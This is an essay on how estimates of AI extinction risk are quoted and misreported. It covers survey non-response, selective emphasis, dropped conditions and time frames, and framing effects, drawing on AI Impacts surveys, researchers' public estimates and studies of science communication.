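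Palisade Research, a non-profit, published video interviews that month with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about half and compared it to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent, which he called absurdly high. SMARTmania reports that Palisade acknowledges the sample isn't representative. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. At the time, it had published twelve of the 22 interviews it had recorded.

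An article about those interviews could easily lead with Irving's figure and never mention how Palisade found him. It could also quote a higher figure from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

There can be good reasons to give Irving's view more weight than the average respondent's. He has worked at two of the leading companies, and researchers at such companies are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts survey, since these companies now publish less at the conferences it samples from. A journalist who wants to know what insiders think should therefore ask them, but she shouldn't use their estimates to decide which of them to quote. If she chooses them for their experience and reports every answer, readers can see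 how unusual the highest one is.

### The people who didn't answer

A survey doesn't pick out the highest estimates as a journalist might, but its respondents still select themselves. In the December 2024 survey, about nine in ten of the people invited never replied. Roughly 760 people, or 4 percent of the 19,874 addresses, gave at least a 10 percent chance. The share of invited researchers who hold that view could therefore range from about 4 percent, if everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, to about 96 percent, if they would all have given at least 10 percent. Neither extreme is believable, but the response rate alone doesn't exclude either.

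A more realistic worry appears in an online discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how large the bias might be, and gave the example of worried researchers being three times as likely to answer as unworried ones. To see what this would do to the latest figures, call anyone worried who gave at least 10 percent. Out of every 100 respondents, 51 are worried and 49 are not. If the worried were three times as likely to reply, the 51 should count for only a third as much, which is 17. The share of worried researchers would then be

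17 / (17 + 49) ≈ 26 percent.

The same adjustment would lower the share giving estimates of at least 25 percent from 26 to 13 percent. A bias of that size would reduce "half of AI researchers" to "a quarter".

AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the 2023 survey did not have a selection bias that large. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and the researchers paid people to take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end of the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Even if the least worried 5 percent had left and the least worried 5 percent of the remainder had skipped the question, the median would still have been 5 percent.

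AI Impacts' best evidence that alarmed specialists did not push up the survey result comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey out of fear of extinction. Their median was 5 percent, the same as for the whole group, but it should have been lower if alarmed specialists had raised the overall figure.

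This doesn't rule out every bias. Women were about two thirds as likely to respond as people in general, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, but gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate pulled the result down. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The effect on estimates of catastrophe is unclear, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful may also expect it to become very dangerous.

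The 2023 checks make a threefold bias hard to believe, but the response rate was 15 percent then and has since dropped to about 10 percent. AI Impacts cites research suggesting that around 10 percent is normal for a survey sent to over 20,000 people. A normal response rate can still produce a skewed sample, and the 51 percent could be wrong by many percentage points.

### "Half of AI researchers"

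The best-known use of these surveys is probably the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, made a version of this claim in a widely watched talk in the spring of 2023. Max Tegmark, a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, repeated it in an essay for Time.

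The claim comes from AI Impacts' 2022 survey. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two conferences, and 738 responded, a rate of 17 percent. Of those, 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Rounding 48 percent up to half is harmless, but shortening the outcome to "extinction" is more serious, because the survey gave extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

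AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported a median answer of 5 percent to that same question, although 48 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more. The gap is this large because people answering such questions tend to choose round numbers, and the next popular answer below 10 percent is 5. If a few more respondents had said 10 percent, the median would have doubled.

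A campaigner could therefore choose between "half of researchers see at least a 10 percent chance" and "the typical researcher sees a 5 percent chance". Harris and Tegmark used the more alarming sentence. When the 2023 survey results came out in January 2024, headlines used the 5 percent figure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes those headlines as variations on a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The two surveys had similar results. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the question.

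Using the lower number didn't protect the survey from the charge of exaggeration, as that article's title shows. Some critics object that publishing AI papers gives nobody special knowledge of humanity's future, and that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey. AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are rough and probably not very reliable, but argues that they still help to counter the common assurance that nobody who works in AI is worried. This is a good defence of the survey, but it shows only that many researchers take the danger seriously, not that the danger is anywhere near 10 percent.

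Another objection was that only about 4 percent of the 4,271 people invited in 2022, or about 170, answered the question about extinction. But AI Impacts assigns many questions to respondents at random so that it can fit more into the survey. In 2023, each version of the extinction question went to between a quarter and a half of respondents, or fewer. In 2022, 170 people would be a little under a quarter of those who responded, which is about what this design would produce. The other respondents didn't answer the question because they were never shown it.

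People who answer a survey may hold different opinions from those who refuse, but 170 people picked at random from 738 respondents should have opinions similar to the rest. The smaller sample only makes the estimate less precise. With 170 answers, a share near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way, compared with about 3.6 points for 738. The fair complaint about the 2022 survey is therefore that 83 percent of the people contacted never responded. AI Impacts also says that every respondent in 2023 got a question about "extremely bad" outcomes, the kind that produced the 48 percent figure, and that its other surveys were very similar.

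According to AI Impacts, the survey in this field with a 4 percent response rate is the University College London one, which Karanam used to argue that AI researchers aren't concerned about extinction. Anyone who dismisses the 2022 survey because of a 4 percent response rate should be at least as doubtful about the University College London survey.

The December 2024 survey supports the claim better than earlier results did. In it, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and the median answer to the general question rose to 10 percent. With 1,489 answers, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, not counting any effect of non-response. "Half" and "at least 10 percent" therefore accurately describe the respondents. But the outcome still includes permanent disempowerment, so a speaker who says only "extinction" claims more than the survey supports. It would be accurate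 to say that about half of the AI researchers who answered a large survey in late 2024 saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

That sentence is also a better guide to expert opinion than any individual's 50 or 70 percent, because it includes how many people hold the view. But it leaves out how low the other half's estimates were. Listeners may assume they were just below 10 percent or close to zero. Adding the median or the mean does little to settle this, but adding how many people gave 1 percent or less would. The answers are also old for this field and predate the public alarm of 2026, so researchers may think differently now.

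### One's own number or a pooled one

Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of extinction is 50 percent but knows that most of her colleagues think it is much lower. If someone asks what she believes, she could give her own figure, or a lower one that allows for the possibility that her colleagues are right. Both are honest answers to different questions, but listeners often can't tell which one they have heard.

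Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, was similarly uncertain in September 2026. He told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", and added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes both remarks. Calling an estimate reasonable is not quite the same as offering it as one's own, and the figure was very close to the one Hubinger gave that month. Hinton may only have been saying that Hubinger's estimate was acceptable, in which case the two experts did not arrive at 10 percent separately.

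Suppose the five imaginary experts from earlier, who answered 1, 2, 5, 12 and 80 percent, compare notes and each moves halfway towards the mean of 20 percent. Their new estimates are 10.5, 11, 12.5, 16 and 50 percent. The mean is still 20, but the median has risen from 5 to 12.5 and four of the five now seem to roughly agree, even though nobody has learned anything about AI. A journalist who surveyed them afterwards could report that the typical expert sees a 12.5 percent chance, and would be mistaking the influence of one very worried person for a broad consensus.

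For this reason, a survey should ask people for their own estimates and pool them afterwards. A pooled figure is still more useful to someone deciding what to do about the risk. A public speaker should usually say whether she is giving her own estimate or a pooled one. If she says "I think it's 50 percent, though most researchers I know would say far less", her listeners learn her opinion and how unusual it is. Without the second half, they may take 50 percent for a normal view, as the councillor did.

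Pooling works best when the estimates are independent, because their errors then tend to cancel out. Kauk's November 2026 study of language models is an extreme example of estimates that aren't independent. Kauk put the general question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the 0 to 70 percent among researchers.

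A campaigner could truthfully say that 241 AI systems, asked separately, put the risk at about 10 percent, but quoting them as confirmation of the researchers' estimates would probably mean counting mostly the same opinions twice. The models learned from human writing, which probably included published polls on this question, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by later training.

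Kauk found two patterns that simple copying doesn't explain. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave roughly the same best guess but a higher upper limit. He thinks this might fit with models gaining some knowledge of their own abilities, but says it doesn't show that they have. He suggests testing this by training a model without the published estimates and asking again.

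## What happens when conditions and uncertainty are left out?

A probability such as 10 percent means little until a reader knows five things about it:

- the outcome, since extinction, a takeover by AI and a very costly accident are different events;
- the time frame, since 10 percent over four years is a more urgent danger than 10 percent over ten;
- the condition, if the estimate holds only provided that something does or doesn't happen;
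- whose judgment it is;
- the range, meaning how far from the quoted figure the speaker or other experts think the answer could lie.

When a message leaves out the conditions or uncertainty attached to a number, readers tend to fill the gap with their own assumptions. If those assumptions are wrong, readers end up with a false belief even though the number is accurate.

### What became of Hubinger's 10 percent

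Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation thread that AI developers sincerely think AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no probability. Evan Hubinger replied, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), which carries the BBC's report, adds that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and worried about systems that might soon improve themselves.

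Hubinger's reply gave the outcome, the speaker, a lower bound and a period ending in September 2036. He attached no condition, so the natural reading is that the figure already accounts for whatever precautions people will take.

The body of the Los Angeles Times article reported all this correctly, but the summary at the top attributed one researcher's estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic". It also gave the estimate as the chance that AI could "wipe out humanity this decade", which had about four years left, when the estimate covered ten years.

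To see how much the change of period matters, take Hubinger's figure as exactly 10 percent and suppose that the danger is the same every year. The end of 2030 was then about 4.3 years away, so the chance of extinction by that date would be

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4 percent. Someone who believed the summary would have more than doubled it. The danger is unlikely to be so even in reality. Since Hubinger thought the present risk low, he may put less than 4.4 percent before 2031, or he may put more if he expects self-improving systems very soon.

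The mistake was easy to make. Hubinger began with "Jacob is correct here", endorsing a sentence that contained the earlier deadline, and switched from "we" to "I personally" only when he gave the number. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, went further and attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon, along with Coxon's own deadline. The summary points under that headline distinguished between the two men.

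Some of the errors made the warning milder. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped "more than" from the headline and opened the article by saying that the 10 percent applied "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post contains no such condition, so readers of the article may conclude that his overall estimate is lower than the one he gave. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla* extended Coxon's "end of the decade" to ten years. Errors in both directions suggest haste more than a campaign, and a critic who cited only the alarming ones would also be using selective emphasis.

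Sometimes the probability is left out. *Will AI kill us all* (Klainerman, 2026) calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible and objects to "sweeping predictions presented with unwarranted certainty". Hubinger's estimate may have other faults, but it doesn't express certainty, since it is compatible with an almost 90 percent chance that nothing of the kind happens within ten years.

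### Which outcome the number describes

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) combined extinction and permanent disempowerment in one question, but the headline of AI Impacts' 2024 press release about the survey mentioned only extinction. A respondent who put extinction at 1 percent and disempowerment without extinction at 9 percent would answer 10 percent, and someone who had read only the headline would think she put extinction at 10 percent. Readers can't recover the separate estimates from the combined answers. Two of the three versions of the question set no deadline and the third covered the next 100 years, so none of the answers supports a claim about this decade.

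People inside the field confuse outcomes too. In November 2026 Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wrote that he worried "humanity might no longer be in control of our future within 3-12 months". The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, quotes a reply from an OpenAI employee, who complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction while others mean a gradual loss of influence. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, combines two outcomes for satire by imagining a salesman who admits to a "2 to 25 percent chance" that his microwaves will destroy the human race. The 2 percent comes from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who was talking about extinction. The 25 percent comes from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and Smith notes that one of Amodei's phrases for it was that things "go really, really badly".

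The word "catastrophic" is even more open to interpretation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk. On average, they gave a 21.5 percent probability that AI's dangerous capabilities would lead to catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took additional precautions. For 18 of the 24 risks, the figure was at least 10 percent.

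A newspaper could accurately report that experts see a one-in-five chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. Readers who remembered Hubinger's post would think that these experts saw twice the risk he did, over a period half as long. But the study counted harm as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A million people is about one in 8,000 of the world's population, and a financial loss that large might not kill anyone. The study also cites a forecast of roughly 3 percent for extinction from AI this century.

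Saeri and colleagues disclose the thresholds in their abstract. They also warn that experts may have pictured one kind of harm and neglected the others, and that the thresholds may not be equally severe, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They add that small changes to the thresholds could move individual risks above or below 10 percent. These caveats make the count of 18 less certain than it sounds.

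A number can also be reported as the probability of an event when it measures something else. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions several hundred people for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In 2025 it reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The panellists had actually estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match to reality. After readers objected, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

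The 23 percent figure stayed the same, but its meaning changed a good deal. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23 percent of her colleagues to judge it rapid. She would answer 23, although she gives the rapid scenario no chance. We therefore can't tell from the answers how likely the experts thought the rapid scenario was.

### Estimates that depend on a condition

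OpenAI's Marcus Williams gave an estimate of 70 percent within three years, which applied only if governments didn't regulate AI and the companies didn't slow down together. According to Aaj Tak's *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?*, he added that regulation and a slowdown were both still quite possible. The Hindi headline kept the 70 percent and the three years but dropped the condition, which the article explained at length.

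His overall estimate depends on two numbers he didn't give. Call *q* the chance that nobody regulates AI or slows it down, and *r* the risk of extinction if somebody does. The overall risk is then

0.7*q* + *r*(1 − *q*).

If *q* is 50 percent and *r* is 10 percent, this comes to 0.35 + 0.05, or 40 percent. With *r* unchanged, it falls to 22 percent if *q* is 20 percent and rises to 64 percent if *q* is 90 percent. A reader who takes 70 percent as Williams's overall estimate could be nearly right or about three times too high.

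The reader also misses Williams's practical point, that people could greatly reduce the danger by acting. Stated without conditions, the 70 percent figure sounds like a reason to give up.

Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave an estimate with a similar structure in his Hinton Lectures. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Some people might survive such a takeover, so "Christiano puts extinction at 50 percent" would misstate the outcome and omit the condition. His condition may matter less than Williams's, though, because he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

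### A title with a year in it

In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they surpass human ability in mid-2027 and become superintelligent by early 2028. In one ending, they later kill everyone. The title gives a single year, but a co-author's launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays a Guardian article, reports that 2027 was the group's most likely year and that some members expected it to take longer. Kokotajlo later wrote that their estimates were already later than 2027 when they published.

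A forecaster's most likely year for an event can come well before her median, the date by which she thinks the event has an even chance of happening. Suppose she assigns a 10 percent chance to 2026, 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 10 percent to 2029 and the remaining 45 percent to later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but she sees only a 30 percent chance that the event will happen by the end of that year, and her median falls in 2029. If she calls her scenario "2027", she conceals how much of her forecast falls in other years.

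The group's dates then moved later, and afterwards earlier again. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. The Japanese editor 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new model's central dates and stresses that they come from a probability model and are not fixed. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his own date for automated coding earlier again. After the research group METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

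| When | Whose estimate | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The "AI 2027" scenario | Superintelligence | Early 2028 |
| December 2025 | The group's model | Full automation of coding | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | The group's model | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| Before April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Full automation of coding | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 |
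| Before November 2026 | Lifland | AI that replaces human AI researchers | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Lifland | AI that replaces human AI researchers | 2027 |

Part of the movement comes from comparing different kinds of estimate. The May 2031 and late 2029 dates are for the same milestone and project, but one is a model's output and the other is Kokotajlo's judgment. Antena 3 announced in its headline that the end was coming later and that AI would no longer destroy the world soon. Anyone who knew only the title "AI 2027" would have taken this as a retreat from a firm prediction, but the group had never made one.

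The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, but the post's title omits that assumption and says the intelligence explosion will apparently happen in 2027 "after all". The post gives only a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. thezvi, who is also alarmed, puts the chance of AI replacing human researchers in 2027 at under 50 percent and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing far worse on real work than such forecasts imply. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even within that community, most people think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

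The year in the title looks more plausible now than it did in January 2026. Even if it turns out to be right, readers who took it in 2025 as the date by which the group firmly expected superintelligence misunderstood what the group believed.

### Where the caveats go missing

These problems began with the research groups, not with journalists. AI Impacts wrote its own press release, the Forecasting Research Institute misdescribed its own question, and the "AI 2027" group chose its own title. Research on health news suggests that this is common.

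*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the underlying studies and with 668 news stories. A third of the press releases made stronger causal claims than the studies supported. When a press release did so, 81 percent of the related news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it didn't. For conclusions about humans drawn from animal research, the figures were 86 and 10 percent. Much of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press releases, though the comparison can't prove that they caused it, since press officers and reporters may exaggerate the same findings independently.

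Two years later, the same group added press releases from scientific journals, bringing the total to 996 releases and 1,250 news stories. The odds of a news story containing a caveat were more than nine times as high when the press release contained one, and journalists were no less likely to cover research whose release included a caveat.

In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams and colleagues (2019) tested this with a randomised trial. They suggested changes to 312 press releases from nine press offices, and some of the suggestions added an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. Such a statement appeared in 15 percent of news stories when the release was assigned to get one and 10 percent when it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But press officers could ignore the suggestions. When the researchers sorted the releases by what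 they actually contained, the figures were 20 percent for releases with a statement and zero for those without. That comparison is no longer random, because officers who accept a caveat may differ from those who refuse it. Caveats did not reduce news coverage in either analysis.

Together, these studies suggest that a caveat is much more likely to reach readers if the original announcement includes it, though most stories will still leave it out. Nobody has run such a trial on warnings about AI. Many of those warnings also begin as personal posts, with no press officer involved, so the speaker has more control over the first version but less over the next.

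### Does stating uncertainty cost trust?

Speakers may leave out a range because they fear that admitting doubt will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested whether it does with 5,780 participants in five experiments, including a preregistered replication on a national sample and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those who saw one regarded the numbers as less certain, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of that drop came from verbal statements of uncertainty rather than numerical ranges.

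A message that leaves out uncertainty can lose more trust when the facts change than one that acknowledges it. Batteux and colleagues (2022), in *The negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, showed 328 British adults a government announcement about how well Covid-19 vaccines worked. One version sounded certain and the other acknowledged uncertainty. Everyone then read conflicting information. Trust in the government fell further among those who had read the certain version, a fairly small difference of 0.34 standard deviations. AI forecasts are a close parallel because the dates in the table moved so often, although people may judge a government differently from a researcher giving a personal opinion.

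These reassuring results may not fully apply to AI risk, because the ranges in van der Bles's experiments surrounded estimates of existing facts, whereas much of the uncertainty about extinction from AI comes from disagreement among experts. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, found that numerical error ranges tended to have neutral or positive effects on audiences, while disagreement among experts tended to have negative ones. A campaigner who says "10 percent, but experts range from almost zero to 70" may therefore lose some trust. But the disagreement is real, and if she left out the range to keep her listeners' trust, she would be concealing it from them.

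### Who answers for a missing caveat

Whoever removes a caveat should be the first to answer for it. Hubinger put the period, the speaker and the "more than" in the same short sentence as his number, and he could hardly have done more to keep them together. The people who produced the summary are at fault for "this decade". Williams also attached his condition to his figure.

The "AI 2027" group has a weaker defence. More people see a title than a subtitle on a co-author's blog, and experienced writers can foresee that most people who hear of a scenario will never open it. The same goes for the headline of a press release. The health studies strengthen this point, since they suggest that the wording at the source influences what readers eventually see.

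A speaker can also acquire some responsibility for correcting misquotations after publication, though nobody can correct every misquotation of a post that millions have read. If a researcher notices that a national newspaper has turned her conditional 70 percent into an unconditional prediction, she could correct it with one public sentence. If she stays silent because the alarming version helps her cause, she is letting people believe something she knows is false. The Forecasting Research Institute did the opposite when it changed its report.

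### Short messages

Every headline has to omit something. An omission matters when it would give many readers a substantially different idea of the danger. Hubinger's job title can be left out, for example, because readers don't need it to understand his estimate. Several of the errors above didn't come from a lack of space. Chen's headline has ten words, and "Over 10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2036, Says Evan Hubinger" corrects the number, the date and the speaker in eleven.

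Professional headline writers managed it the same day. The Tom's Hardware headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, goes on to give the ten-year period and attribute the claim to an Anthropic safety researcher. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* omits the period, but the article's first sentence gives it. Someone who reads only the CBS headline can at least notice that it gives no date, but "this decade" gives a reader no reason to look further.

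Conditions are usually easy to keep, since "without regulation" takes only two words. Ranges are harder, especially when experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. A writer without room for the range can still write "one researcher estimates", which at least signals that others may disagree. If that won't fit either, she can leave the number out of the headline and put it in the first paragraph, where there is room to explain it.

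## Can wording alone make an accurate figure misleading?

Suppose a survey asks AI researchers only about extinction, and the median answer is 5 percent. At a town meeting, a campaigner says the typical researcher sees a 5 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A spokesman for an AI company then says the typical researcher sees a 95 percent chance that it won't. Anyone in the hall could work out one figure from the other, so neither speaker has hidden anything. Even so, people who heard only the campaigner would probably be more worried than people who heard only the spokesman.

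This would be a framing effect, a change in judgment that comes from how someone presents information. *Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* separates two kinds of framing. In equivalence framing, speakers word the same fact differently, as the campaigner and the spokesman did. In emphasis framing, they choose different true facts, as when one newsletter about AI leads with extinction and another with lost jobs. Quoting only the highest estimate is also emphasis framing. Equivalence framing is the better test of whether wording alone can mislead, because the audience gets the same information either way.

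### The disease problem

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. Some students chose between two programmes described by the number of lives saved:

- one would save 200 people;
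- the other had a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody.

Other students read about the same programmes described by the number of deaths:

- under one, 400 people would die;
- under the other, there was a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would.

The gamble saves 600 × 1/3 = 200 people on average, the same number as the certain outcome, and the two groups read equivalent descriptions of each programme. Yet 72 percent of the first group chose the certain outcome, while 78 percent of the second group chose the gamble.

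Later researchers have found the same pattern, though it was often weaker. *Online panels in social science research* reports results from people recruited through MTurk (Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks) and Prime Panels (a survey service). The table shows how many people chose the certain outcome.

| Group | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1981 | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
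| MTurk workers | 73.7% | 41.0% | 32.7 points |
| Prime Panels members who passed a screening test | 63.7% | 37.1% | 26.6 points |

About a quarter of the MTurk workers had already seen the problem, but the effect was about the same size for them as for the others.

The general size of framing effects is harder to estimate. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* lists several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Some combine every kind of framing, while others cover only risky choices or only persuasive messages. Some also don't correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour studies that find an effect, so their averages may be too high.

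The same review describes a 2001 experiment by Druckman, who stated both halves of the certain outcome: "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die." The framing effect disappeared. The reason is unclear, but "200 people will be saved" may leave some readers unsure what happens to the other 400. If they take the phrase to mean "at least 200", the two versions of the problem aren't quite equivalent to them.

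### What a choice of words tells the listener

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that reacting to a frame can be sensible, because speakers don't choose their words at random. According to *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, people call a half-litre glass containing a quarter of a litre of water "half full" more often if it was empty earlier than if it was full. They describe whatever has increased compared with a reference point, which can be the earlier state or what they would have expected. A listener who hears "half full" can therefore reasonably guess that someone has been filling the glass. *A good tennis player does not lose matches* explains that positive and negative descriptions draw listeners' attention to different reference points, so they interpret the same thing differently.

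*Computational meaningfulness as the source of beneficial cognitive biases* applies the idea to medicine. A doctor who describes a treatment by its survival rate signals that it is relatively successful, while citing its death rate signals the opposite. The article compares this with implicature.

Suppose the people at the town meeting had always assumed that the chance of extinction was practically zero. The spokesman's "95 percent chance that it won't" is true, but its wording suggests to them that the news is good, when it is far worse than they had assumed. He could withdraw that suggestion without contradicting himself by adding "which is a frightening number". In these respects a slanted frame resembles a false implicature. But if the same people had spent the week reading that human survival was a coin toss, 5 percent would be good news, and the campaigner's wording would be the misleading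 one. Whether a frame is slanted depends partly on what the audience already believed.

Misleading wording around an accurate figure is usually a smaller fault than selective quotation. The councillor who heard that "some experts put the risk at 50 percent" could not work out the median from that sentence. The people at the meeting have the whole figure, so the wording can distort only their sense of whether it is high or low. That distortion still matters, because few people know how worried to be when told only that a risk is 5 percent.

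Psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer concludes in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* that whether people give the same answer under every wording is a poor general test of their rationality. He accepts that signals from the speaker don't explain all framing effects. He also cites a review of hundreds of framing studies that found none in which framing had harmed people's health or wealth. This finding is only slightly reassuring about extinction, because no experiment could measure the harm from misjudging an event that can happen only once.

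The campaigner's and the spokesman's wordings are equivalent only if both refer to the same outcome. If the survey had asked about extinction or disempowerment, as most surveys do, the spokesman could still truthfully say that there was at least a 95 percent chance of avoiding extinction. But he couldn't truthfully say "a 95 percent chance that we'll be fine", because that 95 percent would include wars, mass unemployment and every other disaster short of permanent disempowerment.

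### "1 in 10" and "could"

"1 in 10" and "10 percent" are the same number, but "1 in 10" is easier to misunderstand when the subject is extinction. If a disease kills 1 in 10 patients, the other nine survive, so a listener may take a "1 in 10 risk of extinction" as the much milder claim that one person in ten would die. The speaker means one chance in ten that everyone dies, and saying it that way avoids the problem.

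Changing a percentage to a count doesn't remove the effect of positive or negative wording either. In *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims*, people chose between two drugs after reading a replication rate, meaning how often a finding had held up when researchers repeated the study. When the rate was 43 percent, 80 percent of people favoured one of the drugs under the positive wording and 43 percent did under the negative wording. When the rate was "2 of 5", the figures were 81 and 46 percent. Each comparison involved only a little over a hundred people, and choosing a drug is very different from judging extinction risk, but these results show no sign that writing "1 in 10" protects an audience from framing.

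Words such as "could" give no number. "AI could kill everyone" is true whether the chance is one in a billion or 60 percent. Listeners will assume that a speaker wouldn't mention the possibility unless it were likely enough to matter, so "could" tends to convey more than a bare possibility. If challenged, however, the speaker can say she meant only that it was possible. A critic can attack Jacob Coxon's warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" as a prediction, while a supporter can defend it as a possibility.

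The word "could" can also make a warning too mild. If a researcher privately puts the chance that AI causes extinction at 60 percent but tells a reporter only that it "could", readers will assume she had no grounds to say "probably". Giving her number would be clearer.

### The plane that may crash

A popular comparison asks people whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it saw at least a 10 percent chance that it would crash. Nearly everyone would refuse. The comparison does one useful thing, which is to show that 10 percent isn't a small number when lives are at stake. But people also refuse because of what they know about planes, and an estimate of AI risk contains none of that:

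- Aircraft engineers can use test results and records of past crashes, whereas the AI researchers' 10 percent is a judgment with no such record behind it.
- Other planes are far safer, so a 10 percent chance of a crash means that something is wrong with this one and that the passenger should take another. A safer way of building AI may exist, but the estimate doesn't say so.
- A passenger who stays at home loses only a trip. Stopping AI might mean giving up new medicines, and people disagree about how much.
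- A flight is over in hours, but two of the three versions of the AI Impacts question had no deadline.

We can test whether an analogy has added an assumption by removing it and seeing if the reaction changes. Some passengers who refused to board would change their minds if they learned that every plane carries the same 10 percent risk, that this one is taking them to the only hospital that can treat their daughter, and that the danger is spread over the next fifty years. The risk is still 10 percent, so their earlier refusal must have depended on something besides the number.

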